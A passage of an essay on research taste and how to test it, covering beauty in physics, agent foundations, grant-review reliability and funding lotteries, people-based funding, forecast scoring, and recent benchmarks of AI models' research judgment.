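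*Experiment and the Pursuit of Ugly Models* (King, 2025) describes theorists who instead now work on clumsy, implausible models because the models are radically new or easy to test. For example, a few theorists had suggested that matter repels antimatter. Hardly anyone believed it, but CERN was already making antimatter, so experimenters dropped some and showed that gravity doesn't repel it. Any funder can understand testing an idea because it is cheap to check, even if nobody finds the idea attractive.

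### Beauty as a record of past success

The philosopher James McAllister (1989) argues that scientists form their aesthetic standards by induction from past science, which would explain why beauty is sometimes a good guide. When theories with a certain feature keep succeeding, scientists come to find that feature beautiful and look for it in new theories. The preference for simplicity is harder to explain this way, because people already had it in ancient Greece, before there was much successful science to learn from.

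If McAllister is right, scientists' sense of beauty is informative, but only about the kinds of problems that produced it. They do well to follow it when new problems resemble those earlier ones, but otherwise they will keep looking for what worked before, and will find the right theory ugly until it has succeeded often enough to change their taste. Kepler tried to explain the spacing of the planets by fitting the five regular solids between their orbits, but astronomers now regard the spacing as an accident of how the solar system formed.

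Naturalness fits this account fairly well. Symmetries had repeatedly helped physicists solve problems in building the Standard Model, so theorists expected another symmetry to explain the Higgs mass. As far as anyone can tell from the LHC, the pattern didn't continue where they expected. The theorists in King's paper have already changed what they work on, without waiting to find the new work beautiful.

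### Elegance in agent foundations

Agent foundations is the part of alignment research that most resembles theoretical physics. Its researchers look for mathematical theories that would apply to any goal-directed system, including ones nobody has built. A standard starting point is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It shows that any agent whose preferences satisfy a few short axioms will choose as if maximising the average of a single score, called utility. The theorem is simple, and it applies to gamblers, companies and machines alike. It may or may not describe a language model, which learns its habits from training and not from axioms.

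In the essay *Agent foundations*, a researcher describes reading mathematics books, pacing around and trying to prove theorems. The researcher finds it "hard to even think of how experiments would be relevant" and thinks running some would only tick a box on a form, but does choose mathematics based on beliefs about how the ideas could eventually apply to reality. One critic answered that a person in this position cannot discover that a theory is wrong for the question. *Scrying, Modeling, and Nerdsnipe* defends the field on different grounds, arguing that AI safety lacks the right concepts and that this style of mathematics aims to inspire new ones.

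Some people in AI safety do talk about elegance. One advised newcomers to study learning theory or causality if they wanted attractive mathematics. Another complained that amateurs read Hamming and the physicist Eugene Wigner on the surprising usefulness of mathematics and conclude that an elegant idea will probably apply to the real world. Survivorship bias makes that conclusion tempting, because there are no famous essays about elegant mathematics that never found a use.

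Like theoretical physics, agent foundations has few decisive experiments and a small community of researchers who read much of the same work, so a mistaken taste could last a long time. Experienced safety researchers disagree a lot about proposals, but those in one specialty may agree more.

Agent foundations is worse off than physics in other ways. Physicists formed their taste on theories that had passed precise tests. Agent foundations has no comparable run of successes with real AI systems, so its researchers must have acquired their taste mostly from mathematics, economics and computer science. On McAllister's account, researchers who formed their taste on AI's recent history would have a different one, because the biggest advances came from training larger networks on more data. That taste could also fail with a new kind of system. Naturalness at least gave physicists an energy to search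 at, but when MIRI's search for new foundations failed, Soares couldn't say whether the theory was to blame.

AI theorists have one advantage over physicists, who have to accept whatever laws nature has, because people decide how to build AI systems. If a theorist found an elegant design that was easier to understand and control, developers could use it, provided it worked well enough for them to give up their current designs.

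## Grant review scores and funding people instead of projects

Theorists may wait decades to learn whether a beautiful idea is right. Grant agencies can check their judgment sooner, because they keep reviewers' scores for each proposal and can count the winners' later publications. These records give some evidence on whether funders do better by judging proposals or by choosing researchers and letting them decide what to work on.

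### What review scores predict

At the NIH, panels of scientists score each application. The agency converts the scores to percentiles, with 0 the best, and usually funds applications in that order until the money runs out. The economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha studied 137,215 NIH grants funded between 1980 and 2008. They compared grants that the same panel had scored in the same year, and controlled for the applicants' universities, past grants and earlier publications. Grants with a percentile score about ten points worse led on average to 15% fewer citations, 19% fewer papers in the most cited 1%, and 14% fewer patents that built on the work.

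The review scores contained information that a publication list did not. The gap in citations was about 20% before Li and Agha accounted for earlier publications, and 15% afterwards. Some of that information may still have been about the applicant, because NIH reviewers know who is applying and rate the investigator as well as the plan.

NIH staff funded about 1% of the grants despite scores worse than 50, which would normally rule them out. These grants did better than their scores suggested. This is weak evidence for letting individuals overrule a panel, though staff presumably did so only when they had an unusually good reason.

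Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, used the same data to test whether reviewers can rank good proposals. This matters to the NIH now because some of its institutes have recently funded only about the best-scoring tenth of applications. The study included only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better. Within this group, the score accounted for only about 1% of the variation in grant productivity. Grants that scored 2 or better earned clearly more citations than the rest, but between 3 and 20 the scores barely predicted productivity. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score of 0, 17% produced no citations.

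Given one grant from the more cited half of this group and one from the less cited half, choosing by review score would identify the more cited grant about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

### How both studies can be right

Li and Agha measured average differences, which can be large even when scores poorly predict how any particular grant will do. Fang and colleagues found that grants received on average about 9.6 fewer citations for each extra percentile point, or nearly 100 fewer for ten points. But citations varied enormously, with a median of 116 per grant, a mean of 291 and a standard deviation of 574 in the full sample. Even a weak signal helps an agency that makes thousands of grants, but it is of little use to a funder choosing between two good proposals.

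Gigerenzer, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, suggest that reviewers can recognise the very best proposals and the weak ones but cannot rank those in between. The funding cutoff usually falls in this middle group. The paper also offers another possible explanation for why reviewers agree on the top 2%, which is that those applicants are already famous.

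Neither study provides much evidence about rejected proposals. If panels regularly turn down the most original ideas, those applicants get no grant and no resulting papers appear in the data. Li and Agha think the NIH probably doesn't do this, because among the grants it funded, those with better scores produced more highly cited work. But a panel could rank ordinary proposals sensibly and still misjudge strange ones. This may have happened to the Swiss scientists whose novel work earned them lower ratings.

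### When reviewers read the same proposal

Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, recreated the NIH process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. The reviewers did not agree about the applications' quality in either their scores or their written critiques. An application's outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed it than on the research it proposed. Hamilton (2018), in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, reports that each reviewer was consistent, but some marked proposals down more than others for the same number of weaknesses.

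The study sounds like proof that grant review is arbitrary, and some people have read it that way. However, the NIH had funded all 25 applications, so they were all good. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, in *Local versus global inter-rater reliability for evaluating the internal validity*, explain why this matters. Statisticians define the reliability of a single review as

R = V / (V + E)

V is how much the proposals differ in quality, as far as reviewers can jointly tell, and E is how much reviewers differ over the same proposal. Suppose V is 4 and E is 6 across all proposals, which gives a reliability of 4/10, or 0.4. The best fifth of the proposals are much more alike, so V might be only 0.5 among them. Reliability then falls to 0.5/6.5, or about 0.08, even though the reviewers are no worse.

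Erosheva and colleagues found this pattern in 72 applications to a biomedical programme, each with three reviewers. Reliability was about 0.4 across all the applications but low, and sometimes zero, among the top ones. They add that the reviewers used a scale meant for both good and bad proposals. Reviewers might do better if they were given only the best proposals and asked to compare them.

*The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (2016) examined whether pairs of reviewers put an application on the same side of a funding line. Pairs agreed on 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones. The two reviewers' scores were closer together for the top applications, but those scores were also close to the line, so a small difference was enough to put them on opposite sides.

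The largest recent study covers the full range of quality. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. The reliability of a single review was between 0.18 and 0.29. Averaging several reviews helps, according to a standard formula for n reviewers:

Rₙ = nR / (1 + (n − 1)R)

If a single review has a reliability of 0.2, four reviews together have a reliability of 0.5, and twelve have a reliability of 0.75, which researchers commonly call good. The Norwegian funders used three to five reviewers on average, and their combined reviews had a reliability of 0.50 to 0.65. They would have needed between 8 and 14 reviewers to reach 0.75.

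Hand-picked specialists disagreed roughly 15% more than general panel members, though Hesselberg's team had expected them to agree more. Specialists may notice problems that other people miss, or funders may send them the hardest cases. Replacing unusually harsh or generous reviewers wouldn't reduce disagreement much, because harshness and generosity accounted for only 3% of the variation in it. An alignment funder who asks working researchers to read proposals should therefore expect them to disagree.

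Discussion increases agreement within a review panel but not between panels. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Before discussion, agreement between individual reviewers was 0.08. Afterward, agreement within each panel rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels reading the same applications was −0.05. A panel's unanimous verdict is therefore weaker evidence of an application's quality than it seems.

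A more structured review form might help. Gigerenzer and colleagues report that two psychologists on an NIH committee, Hal Arkes and Robyn Dawes, found in the 1990s that reviewers were more consistent when they rated several criteria separately than when they gave one overall score. NIH officials responded badly to the idea of separate ratings. Funders want more than consistency, though, because a form could also make every reviewer overlook the same thing.

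### Drawing lots

If reviewers can't rank good proposals, a funder could stop asking them to. Fang and his co-authors suggest that reviewers pick the top 20% and that the agency then choose among those at random or according to its priorities. If the choice were random, an applicant who got past the reviewers with an awkwardly written hunch would have the same chance as one with a polished theory of impact.

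New Zealand's Health Research Council has done something similar since 2013 with its grants for unusual ideas. Applicants send six anonymous pages, and reviewers decide only whether the idea is workable and might transform its field. The Council then draws lots among those that pass. In a survey of 126 applicants, 63% found this acceptable for exploratory grants, but only 40% wanted it for other kinds of grants.

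The Volkswagen Foundation in Germany ran a more informative version, because it used a jury and a lottery side by side. Its "Experiment!" programme gave up to €120,000 for risky projects. From 2017, a jury picked the best 15 to 20 proposals in each round, and staff then drew the same number from a lottery drum that held all the proposals the jury considered good enough. In *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum*, an article for the Foundation, Knoke reports that 60% of the projects in each group led to publications, and that the two groups produced similar numbers of articles and patent applications. The share of grants going to women rose from one in six to one in four.

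So the jury's favourites produced no more articles and patents than acceptable proposals chosen by lottery. But the programme aimed to find a few spectacular successes, and these counts wouldn't show whether the jury was better at finding them. The groups were also small.

Lotteries have a less obvious weakness, according to Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025), in *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty*. They prove that a funder who can put probabilities on everything never gains expected quality by choosing at random. Suppose proposal A has an expected value of a and proposal B has an expected value of b. If the funder picks A with probability p, the expected result is

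p·a + (1 − p)·b ≤ max(a, b)

The expected value of drawing lots between proposals is an average of their expected values, so it can't exceed the highest of them. Uncertainty alone is therefore not a reason to draw lots, and the funder should choose whichever proposal looks better, even if only slightly.

Goldberg and colleagues think funders have reason to draw lots when they can't assign probabilities they believe in. For example, a funder may know only that proposal A's quality is between 4 and 8 and proposal B's is between 5 and 7. If she always picks A, she may be wrong every time, whereas a coin toss gives her an even chance of picking the better proposal, whichever it is. They also criticise the common practice of giving every proposal above a threshold the same chance of funding, because the draw can reject a proposal while funding one that is clearly worse.

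Funders also have practical reasons to draw lots. American scientists spend an average of 116 hours on each proposal to the National Science Foundation, and panels spend days ranking proposals they can't really tell apart. A German foundation that supports university teaching holds its lottery before reviewing any proposals. Luebber, Krach and colleagues estimate in *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* that this cut the cost of giving out the money. They also found that women submitted 10% more applications and won 23% more of the funded projects.

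Funders who use a lottery assume that, beyond a certain point, neither the reviewers' taste nor the applicants' reasons help them choose between proposals. Someone still has to decide where that point is, so a lottery doesn't settle whether to trust taste.

### The Howard Hughes investigators

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to support three projects. The reviewers liked two of them but thought the third, a way to change a chosen gene in a mammalian cell, was almost certain to fail. The NIH gave him the money but advised him to drop the third project. He put nearly all his effort into it instead, and by 1984 it was working. When he applied for a renewal, the reviewers wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." In 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the work.

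Capecchi said the NIH would have cut him off if the gamble had failed, and people rarely tell stories about the scientists it did cut off. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, looked for better evidence that scientists do more important work when a funder backs them instead of a particular project. They studied the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a wealthy American charity that says it funds "people, not projects". It appoints biologists for five years, usually renews them at least once, and lets them change their line of work whenever they like.

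Howard Hughes investigators are already outstanding when they are appointed, so the economists compared them with NIH-funded scientists in the same subfields who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. They gave more weight to the prizewinners who most resembled the appointees in the ways that mattered to the Institute's selectors. Then they compared how the two groups' work changed over time, so that a lasting difference in ability wouldn't count as an effect of the funding.

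According to the study's preferred estimates, a Howard Hughes appointment increased the number of papers a scientist published by 39%, and the number among the most cited 1% by 96%. Investigators also published 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment. Their papers used more novel keywords, and a wider range of journals cited them.

Azoulay and colleagues take the extra failures as a sign that investigators were doing riskier work. The evidence for this is weaker than it seems, because total output rose too. If output rose by 39% and failures by 35%, the share of papers that failed hardly changed (1.35/1.39 ≈ 0.97), while the share that became great successes rose by about 41% (1.96/1.39 ≈ 1.41). Still, if the Institute's prestige had merely brought every paper more citations, the share of failures should have fallen.

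### Why the study can't isolate freedom

The freedom to change direction was only one of several differences between Howard Hughes and NIH funding. An NIH grant typically lasted three to five years, came with defined aims, and was hard to renew after a failure. Howard Hughes investigators had longer appointments, a lenient first review, and detailed advice from leading scientists. If the Institute dropped them, they kept their funding for another two years.

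The study can't tell whether investigators did better because they had more time or because nobody told them what to study, which makes it hard to draw a lesson about taste. If the reason was time, a funder could demand a careful rationale for every project and then pay for seven years of work, but if it was freedom, the same demand might spoil the effect. The study also has trouble ruling out that investigators had more money, attracted better students, or received more citations because of their new status.

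The Institute also asked for reasons. At renewal, investigators submitted their five best papers and a short research proposal, then defended their work in person before a panel of eminent scientists. They didn't have to stick to the proposal. This is close to asking researchers to explain their choices without holding them to the explanation.

The economists could match scientists only on things they could observe, and the Institute's selectors may have noticed who was about to do something remarkable. If so, some of the 96% is due to the selectors' judgment rather than the funding. That would be an argument for choosing people well, but a funder without such good selectors couldn't expect the same results.

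The blog Nintil, which has examined the study, considers the effect so large that it may be too good to be true, and doubts that the funding model would work beyond a narrow elite. There is little later evidence, and *Funding mechanisms as incentive systems* (Parr, Sarfraz and colleagues, 2026) still relies on this comparison when it describes the benefits of funding people. No funder seems to have run the obvious experiment of randomly assigning equally promising scientists to either long, flexible grants or ordinary ones.

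### Someone has to choose the people

A funder who stops judging projects must judge researchers instead, usually by reputation. Parr and colleagues warn that such awards may reinforce existing advantages.

Canada's health research agency ran two kinds of grant competition, which partly tested the effect of judging people instead of projects. In one, reviewers focused on the scientist's leadership, productivity and vision, and 13.9% of men's applications succeeded, compared with 9.2% of women's. In the other, reviewers focused on the proposed research, and men and women did about equally well. Focusing on the scientist apparently put women at a disadvantage, although the agency hadn't assigned applicants to the two competitions at random.

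Winning one grant also makes it easier to win others. Gigerenzer's team cite a study of a funding competition in which applicants who just made the cut later collected more than twice as much funding as those who just missed it. The two groups had been nearly equal, but the winners had more resources for applying again and many of the losers stopped trying. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* (2026) reports a similar pattern among medical researchers in Britain. Winning an early-career award had no detectable effect on how much they published or how often others cited their work, but it greatly increased the research money they received afterwards. A funder impressed by the grants on someone's CV may therefore be seeing the result of one close decision years ago.

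Funders still have reason to consider the applicant, because past performance predicts future performance to some extent, and anonymous review favours people who write well but can't carry out what they propose. The Australian Research Council compromises by giving the proposal 70% of the weight and the researcher 30%. Li and Agha found that NIH scores still helped to predict success after they accounted for the applicant's record, which supports looking beyond that record.

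### Funding people in alignment

One way alignment funders back people is by making a small investment in a person through a fellowship such as MATS. For a few months, a mentor can watch how the fellow chooses experiments and whether she drops a bad idea. A funder can learn more from this than from a CV, but it takes a lot of the mentor's time and reveals more about the fellow's experimental taste than about her choice of problems.

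In regranting, a donor gives a budget to one person who knows the field, and that person makes grants without having to persuade a committee. Manifund, an online funding platform, has run a regranting programme for AI safety since 2023. Its main attraction is speed, since a regranter can fund an idea within a week of hearing about it.

Regranting also changes which ideas get money. Suppose one of five reviewers gives an unusual project 10 and the other four give it 4. Its average is 5.2, so it loses to a project that everyone rates 6. If those five people were regranters, the enthusiast would fund it. Whether this is an improvement depends on why they disagree. If the enthusiast knows something the others don't, averaging the scores discards useful information. If the ratings are mostly noise, regranting lets the person who most overrates a project decide whether to fund it. Experienced safety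 researchers do disagree a great deal about proposals, but either explanation could account for that.

A private donor who agrees with Ngo that the most important breakthroughs rarely have a theory of change in advance has little reason to ask applicants for one. She can fund people whose research taste she admires, and if she is wrong, she has wasted only her own money. A public fund such as the Alignment Project has to answer to taxpayers and to the hundreds of applicants it rejects, so it needs reasons it can show them.

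However, the donor is relying on two unstated judgments, since the researcher uses taste to pick the problem and the donor uses taste to pick the researcher. Both may have got their taste from the same few friends and the same online forum, in which case the donor's judgment is not much of a check on the researcher's. Regranters may also never hear of a talented person in a country none of them has visited. Polanyi expected scientific opinion to restrain poor choices, but a regranter doesn't need anyone else in the field to agree.

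A Howard Hughes programme for alignment would face further problems. The Institute chooses scientists who have already shown what they can do independently, and after five years it can look at what they discovered. Few alignment researchers have a comparable record, and there is no agreed measure of whether their work made future systems safer. Five years is also a long time to tolerate failure if dangerous systems might arrive sooner. A one-year grant with no fixed project, followed by a conversation about what the researcher tried and why, would keep some of the freedom with a smaller commitment.

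Alignment funders could learn more from their own grant decisions. The Alignment Project, for example, could have given 30 of its 60 first-round grants to the proposals that reviewers liked best and drawn the other 30 by lot from the remaining 71 on its shortlist, much as the Volkswagen Foundation did. If the reviewers' favourites turned out no better than the others, the Project could spend less time debating proposals in later rounds. One round wouldn't be enough to tell, because even if half of the favourites succeeded and only 30% of the others did, chance alone would produce a gap that large more than one time in ten. The Project would need to repeat this over several rounds and decide at the start what would count as success.

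## Testing judgment by advance prediction

A researcher can test her own judgment by writing down, before each experiment, the probability that it will work, and later comparing her predictions with the results. She can start immediately, whereas a funder may need several rounds of grants to find out whether its reviewers choose well. She doesn't have to explain her predictions, so the method works even for judgments she can't put into words. It also guards against hindsight bias, because she can look up what she expected.

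### Scoring a forecast

The usual way to mark such predictions is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. It is the average squared gap between forecasts and outcomes:

B = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the probability the forecaster gave to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

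Suppose two researchers, Asha and Ben, predict whether the same five experiments will work.

| Experiment | Result | Asha | Squared error | Ben | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Worked | 70% | 0.09 | 90% | 0.01 |
| 2 | Worked | 60% | 0.16 | 90% | 0.01 |
| 3 | Failed | 30% | 0.09 | 10% | 0.01 |
| 4 | Failed | 20% | 0.04 | 10% | 0.01 |
| 5 | Failed | 60% | 0.36 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Average | | | 0.148 | | 0.208 |

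Asha and Ben both leaned the right way on the first four experiments and the wrong way on the fifth. Asha scored better because Ben was certain about the fifth. Both beat the 0.24 that someone would have scored by giving every experiment a 40% chance, which was the actual success rate.

Forecasters can't expect to gain by exaggerating. If Asha believes the probability is q but writes p, her expected score is

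(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first part is zero only if she writes what she believes. The second part is the experiment's own uncertainty, which honest forecasting can't reduce.

Five experiments are far too few to show who is better. If the fifth had worked, Ben would have scored 0.008 and Asha 0.108. If the average gap between them stayed at 0.06 and varied as much between experiments as it did here, they would need about 120 experiments to distinguish it clearly from chance. That would take months for a researcher who runs hundreds of quick tests a year, but 24 years for one who completes five projects a year.

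### Who predicts results well

Economists have tested judgment this way in social science. DellaVigna and Pope (*Predicting Experimental Results*, 2018) asked academic experts and other people to forecast the results of 15 ways of getting people to work harder at a task, such as different rates of pay. The experts' average forecast was more accurate than 96% of individual forecasts. Citations, academic rank, field and experience with similar experiments did not predict who would be accurate. Experts did better than non-experts overall, but not at ranking the 15 treatments from best to worst, which is the skill most like choosing between projects.

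A later study, *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025), analysed 53,298 forecasts from the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where people forecast the results of studies before they come out. The forecasts covered 100 projects, 66 of which had results. Forecasters expected larger effects than the studies found, though their average forecast was a good guide to which effects would be large. Expertise in the field did not improve accuracy, and more confident people were less accurate. But those who forecast one study well tended to forecast others well too. Some people therefore have better judgment about results, and a funder would identify them by the accuracy of their past forecasts rather than by their CVs or stated confidence.

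Other researchers have bet on whether published findings would hold up when someone repeated the experiment. In these prediction markets, participants trade contracts that pay out if a finding replicates, so the price estimates the probability that it will. In *Predicting replicability*, Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2021) pooled four such projects covering 103 findings and found that the markets predicted 73% of the outcomes correctly. Simple surveys predicted 66% correctly, according to *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes*.

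Replication Index's *Predicting Replication Outcomes* (2021) shows that the markets were much more accurate when they predicted failure than when they predicted success. Their predictions of failure were right 28 times out of 31, compared with 47 out of 72 for their predictions of success. About half the findings replicated, so making the same bet every time would have been right about half the time. In social psychology, where the blog puts the replication rate at 25%, someone who bet against every finding would be right 75% of the time without knowing anything about them.

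A simple rule can sometimes do as well as the bettors. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* compared several methods, including a rule that used only each finding's p-value, a measure of how surprising a result would be if there were no real effect. This rule was right 76% of the time, compared with 72% for the average survey answer and 69% for the final market price. The differences are small, but the traders' knowledge doesn't seem to have added much.

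Funders could also use bets to decide which experiments to run. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, researchers used a market to choose which of 41 online experiments to repeat. They repeated 26, and average beliefs in a separate survey had a correlation of 0.48 with the outcomes. Funders who did this would need to run some experiments that traders rated poorly, or they would never learn when the traders were wrong.

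### Agreement with experts

In 2026 several groups tested whether AI models have research taste. They first had to decide what counts as a right answer, and anyone scoring human researchers faces the same decision. Some used experts' preferences, some used the papers a field published later, and others used the results of experiments.

For TASTE, Baig and colleagues used experts' preferences. They had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 write AI safety proposals in groups of three, with the proposals in each group responding to the same question. Four experienced researchers scored every proposal in a group from one to five, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. Before the discussion, researchers from different pairs agreed about which of two proposals was better an estimated 53% of the time. After it, agreement was 68% with judgments that researchers said they held with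 strong confidence.

This is more encouraging than the evidence from NIH panels, where discussion increased agreement within panels but not between them. Baig and colleagues compared only researchers who had not discussed the proposals with each other. But the 15-point rise came from discussion and the confidence filter together, so it doesn't show the effect of discussion alone. Some disagreements were also easy to fix because one person had misread the proposal.

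Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points. This left 92 pairs, with estimated agreement of 77%. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60%. With so few pairs, each model's score could be off by about ten points either way, and almost all the models were within the range expected from guessing. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the two proposals responded to different questions.

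The 77% applies to pairs that researchers felt strongly about and scored far apart, so it probably overstates how much they would agree on an ordinary funding decision. Even complete agreement wouldn't show that they were right. Particle physicists, for example, agreed for years that naturalness was a good guide to new particles.

Experts can also be timid in choosing what to pursue. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked scientists to rate AI-written hypotheses about puzzles from their own recent papers, and 5,259 gave usable answers. The likelihood that a hypothesis was true influenced their willingness to pursue it more than twice as much as its novelty did. They preferred hypotheses close to their own work, and senior scientists were less willing to pursue any hypothesis, regardless of its quality. A model that learned to match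 these scientists' preferences perfectly would also learn their caution.

A model could learn someone's taste without anyone explaining it. *TIGER* (2026) trained a separate model on each of two human researchers' ratings of research ideas. The two models predicted their own researcher's preferences between pairs of ideas 77% and 80% of the time, and the other researcher's about 75% of the time. Most of what the models learned was therefore common to both researchers, and could be good judgment or just shared habits.

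Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, avoid this problem by not treating human choices as correct. They describe a model's taste without grading it, recording whether the model agrees with the next step that a paper's authors proposed, consistently prefers a different one, or keeps changing its answer.

### Ratings before and after the work

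Experts may also change their minds once they see results. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto recruited more than 100 natural language processing researchers to write project ideas and review other people's. The reviewers also judged AI-written ideas, without knowing which were which, and found them more novel but slightly less feasible.

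In the follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers each carry out one randomly assigned idea from the first study. Each researcher spent about 100 hours on the idea and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed blind. On a ten-point scale, the average overall score of the AI ideas fell from 5.4 before the work to 3.4 after it, while that of the human ideas fell from 4.6 to 4.0. The AI ideas' initial lead was statistically significant, but the final difference could be due to chance.

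Reviewers of the original ideas often assumed that the method would work. One called the outcome of an AI idea "pretty hard to predict" and said its value depended entirely on the experiments. Reviewers of the finished papers could see whether the method had worked, and they also noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements that hardly any of the earlier reviewers had mentioned.

On most measures, an idea's score before anyone carried it out correlated only weakly with its score afterwards. Among the AI ideas, those rated more exciting beforehand even tended to be rated less exciting as finished papers. Noise probably explains part of this, since reviewers disagree even about the same document. The projects were also small and concerned only ways of prompting language models, and the AI ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The study therefore provides little evidence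 about the ideas of current models, but good evidence that experts struggle to judge a project from its description.

### Matching what a field does next

Research judgment can be tested against published papers instead of expert opinions. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, gave AI agents the literature of four computing fields up to the end of 2025 and had them write more than 90,000 research proposals. They then measured how closely the proposals matched the papers that people in those fields published in 2026, and compared this with how closely those papers matched one another. The proposals reached about 26% of that human level in the literature they cited and 18% in their ideas. They matched papers more often on the problem and the motivation than on the method or the research plan.

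The human level is hard to match because people writing in August 2026 could read work published that spring, while the agents had literature only up to December. But the agents may also have missed good ideas for other reasons, so Zhong and colleagues had 11 reviewers assess 192 proposals and papers without being told which were which. The reviewers gave the AI proposals 50 out of 100 for expected success and the human papers 71. The gap was widest for proposals that matched no human paper, and Zhong and colleagues conclude that these were weaker ideas rather than overlooked opportunities.

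This conclusion relies on reviewers' guesses about whether projects would succeed, which Si and colleagues found unreliable. The reviewers also labelled 86% of the AI proposals as AI-written, so prejudice against AI could have affected their scores. Llama 4 Scout, the model whose ideas matched the most human papers, got the lowest ratings from reviewers, so predicting a field's next papers is evidently a different skill from having good ideas.

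Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models*, trained models to anticipate later papers and raised one model's score from 63.0 to 69.7. They call this target a stand-in for quality "in the narrow sense", and it could be a worse stand-in for quality in alignment research. If Wentworth is right that most of the field avoids the central problems, a model that predicted the field's papers perfectly would produce proposals that mostly avoid those problems too, and a researcher who chose an important problem that everyone else ignored would score badly.

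### Results of experiments

Experimental results depend less on opinion or fashion. Jaffe and Sherburn used them in TasteVal, which gave AI models and 24 human experts the same eight problems in AI research, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model or expert proposed experiments, and a separate AI agent did the programming and ran them on a single processor for up to 40 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn then calculated

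compute multiplier = expert's computing time / model's computing time

where both times are for reaching the same score. They used the best human attempt at each problem as the expert baseline. The best of the 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, so it needed less than half as much computing time as the experts. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.4. Its runs cost an average of $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert's. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

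Models may therefore already have better experimental taste than experts on problems of this kind, but neither group chose the problems, and each problem came with a clear score to improve. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though four problems are too few to rule out chance. They also checked 540 of the models' submissions and found no components new to the literature, and the human experts didn't produce any either.

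Kanke came closer to testing problem choice. In rTaste, six models read seven recent NLP papers and proposed five small experiments for each, working alone or as a team of copies. For every experiment, the agent set a threshold for the result and estimated the probability of passing it. It also ranked the five experiments by how worthwhile they were. Other AI agents then attempted all 415 experiments, including the lowest-ranked. Researchers usually run only their favourite ideas, so they rarely learn how good the rejected ones were.

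The agents' forecasts had a Brier score of 0.192, better than the 0.240 they would have got by using the success rate from the other papers. But a fresh copy of the same model, which saw only the paper and the five plans, forecast about as well. In 38% of cases, the agents' first choice was the experiment that AI auditors valued most, compared with 20% for a random pick. Picking whichever experiment the agent had written down first worked about as well, so this result is weak evidence of taste. No humans took part, so nobody knows whether researchers would have done better.

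Results can also be used to train judgment. For *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) collected 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards and trained a small model to predict which idea in each pair had scored higher. It was right 77% of the time, compared with 61% for OpenAI's much larger GPT-5 without this training. The small model had thousands of clear results to learn from, which are not available to anyone judging which alignment problems matter.

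### Whether the problem mattered

In 2024, sparse autoencoders would have done well by all three standards. Many experts liked them, other researchers were about to publish many papers on them, and their reconstruction scores were improving. But DeepMind's interpretability team later decided that the method hadn't justified the effort.

Suppose the hidden-goal project's team correctly predicts that it will find the planted goal in eight models out of ten. This would show good experimental judgment, but not that the team's method would also work on goals nobody planted. Even after developers have built much more powerful systems, people may disagree about whether the project made those systems safer, because nobody can see what would have happened without it.

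Researchers can still score the earlier steps of a theory of impact. The hidden-goal team could predict whether its method will find an accidental goal within a year. If the method finds none by then, the argument for the project is weaker. Writing down a probability for each step can also show that the whole argument is less likely to be right than it seemed. If each of the five steps has an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, the whole argument has only about a 33% chance of being right (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

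Another option is to have a panel rate the project's importance after three years and ask researchers to predict that rating now. The panel would know much more than today's reviewers, and Si and colleagues found that seeing results changes reviewers' opinions a lot. But this would still test researchers on whether they agree with experts, and they might do well by predicting what will be fashionable.

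### How to get a good score without good judgment

The simplest way to get a good Brier score is to predict outcomes that are easy to predict. An honest forecaster who knows that an experiment has a 95% chance of working can expect a score of 0.0475, compared with 0.25 for an experiment with a 50% chance. A researcher whose funding depended on her score would have a reason to avoid uncertain experiments, which are usually the ones she would learn the most from.

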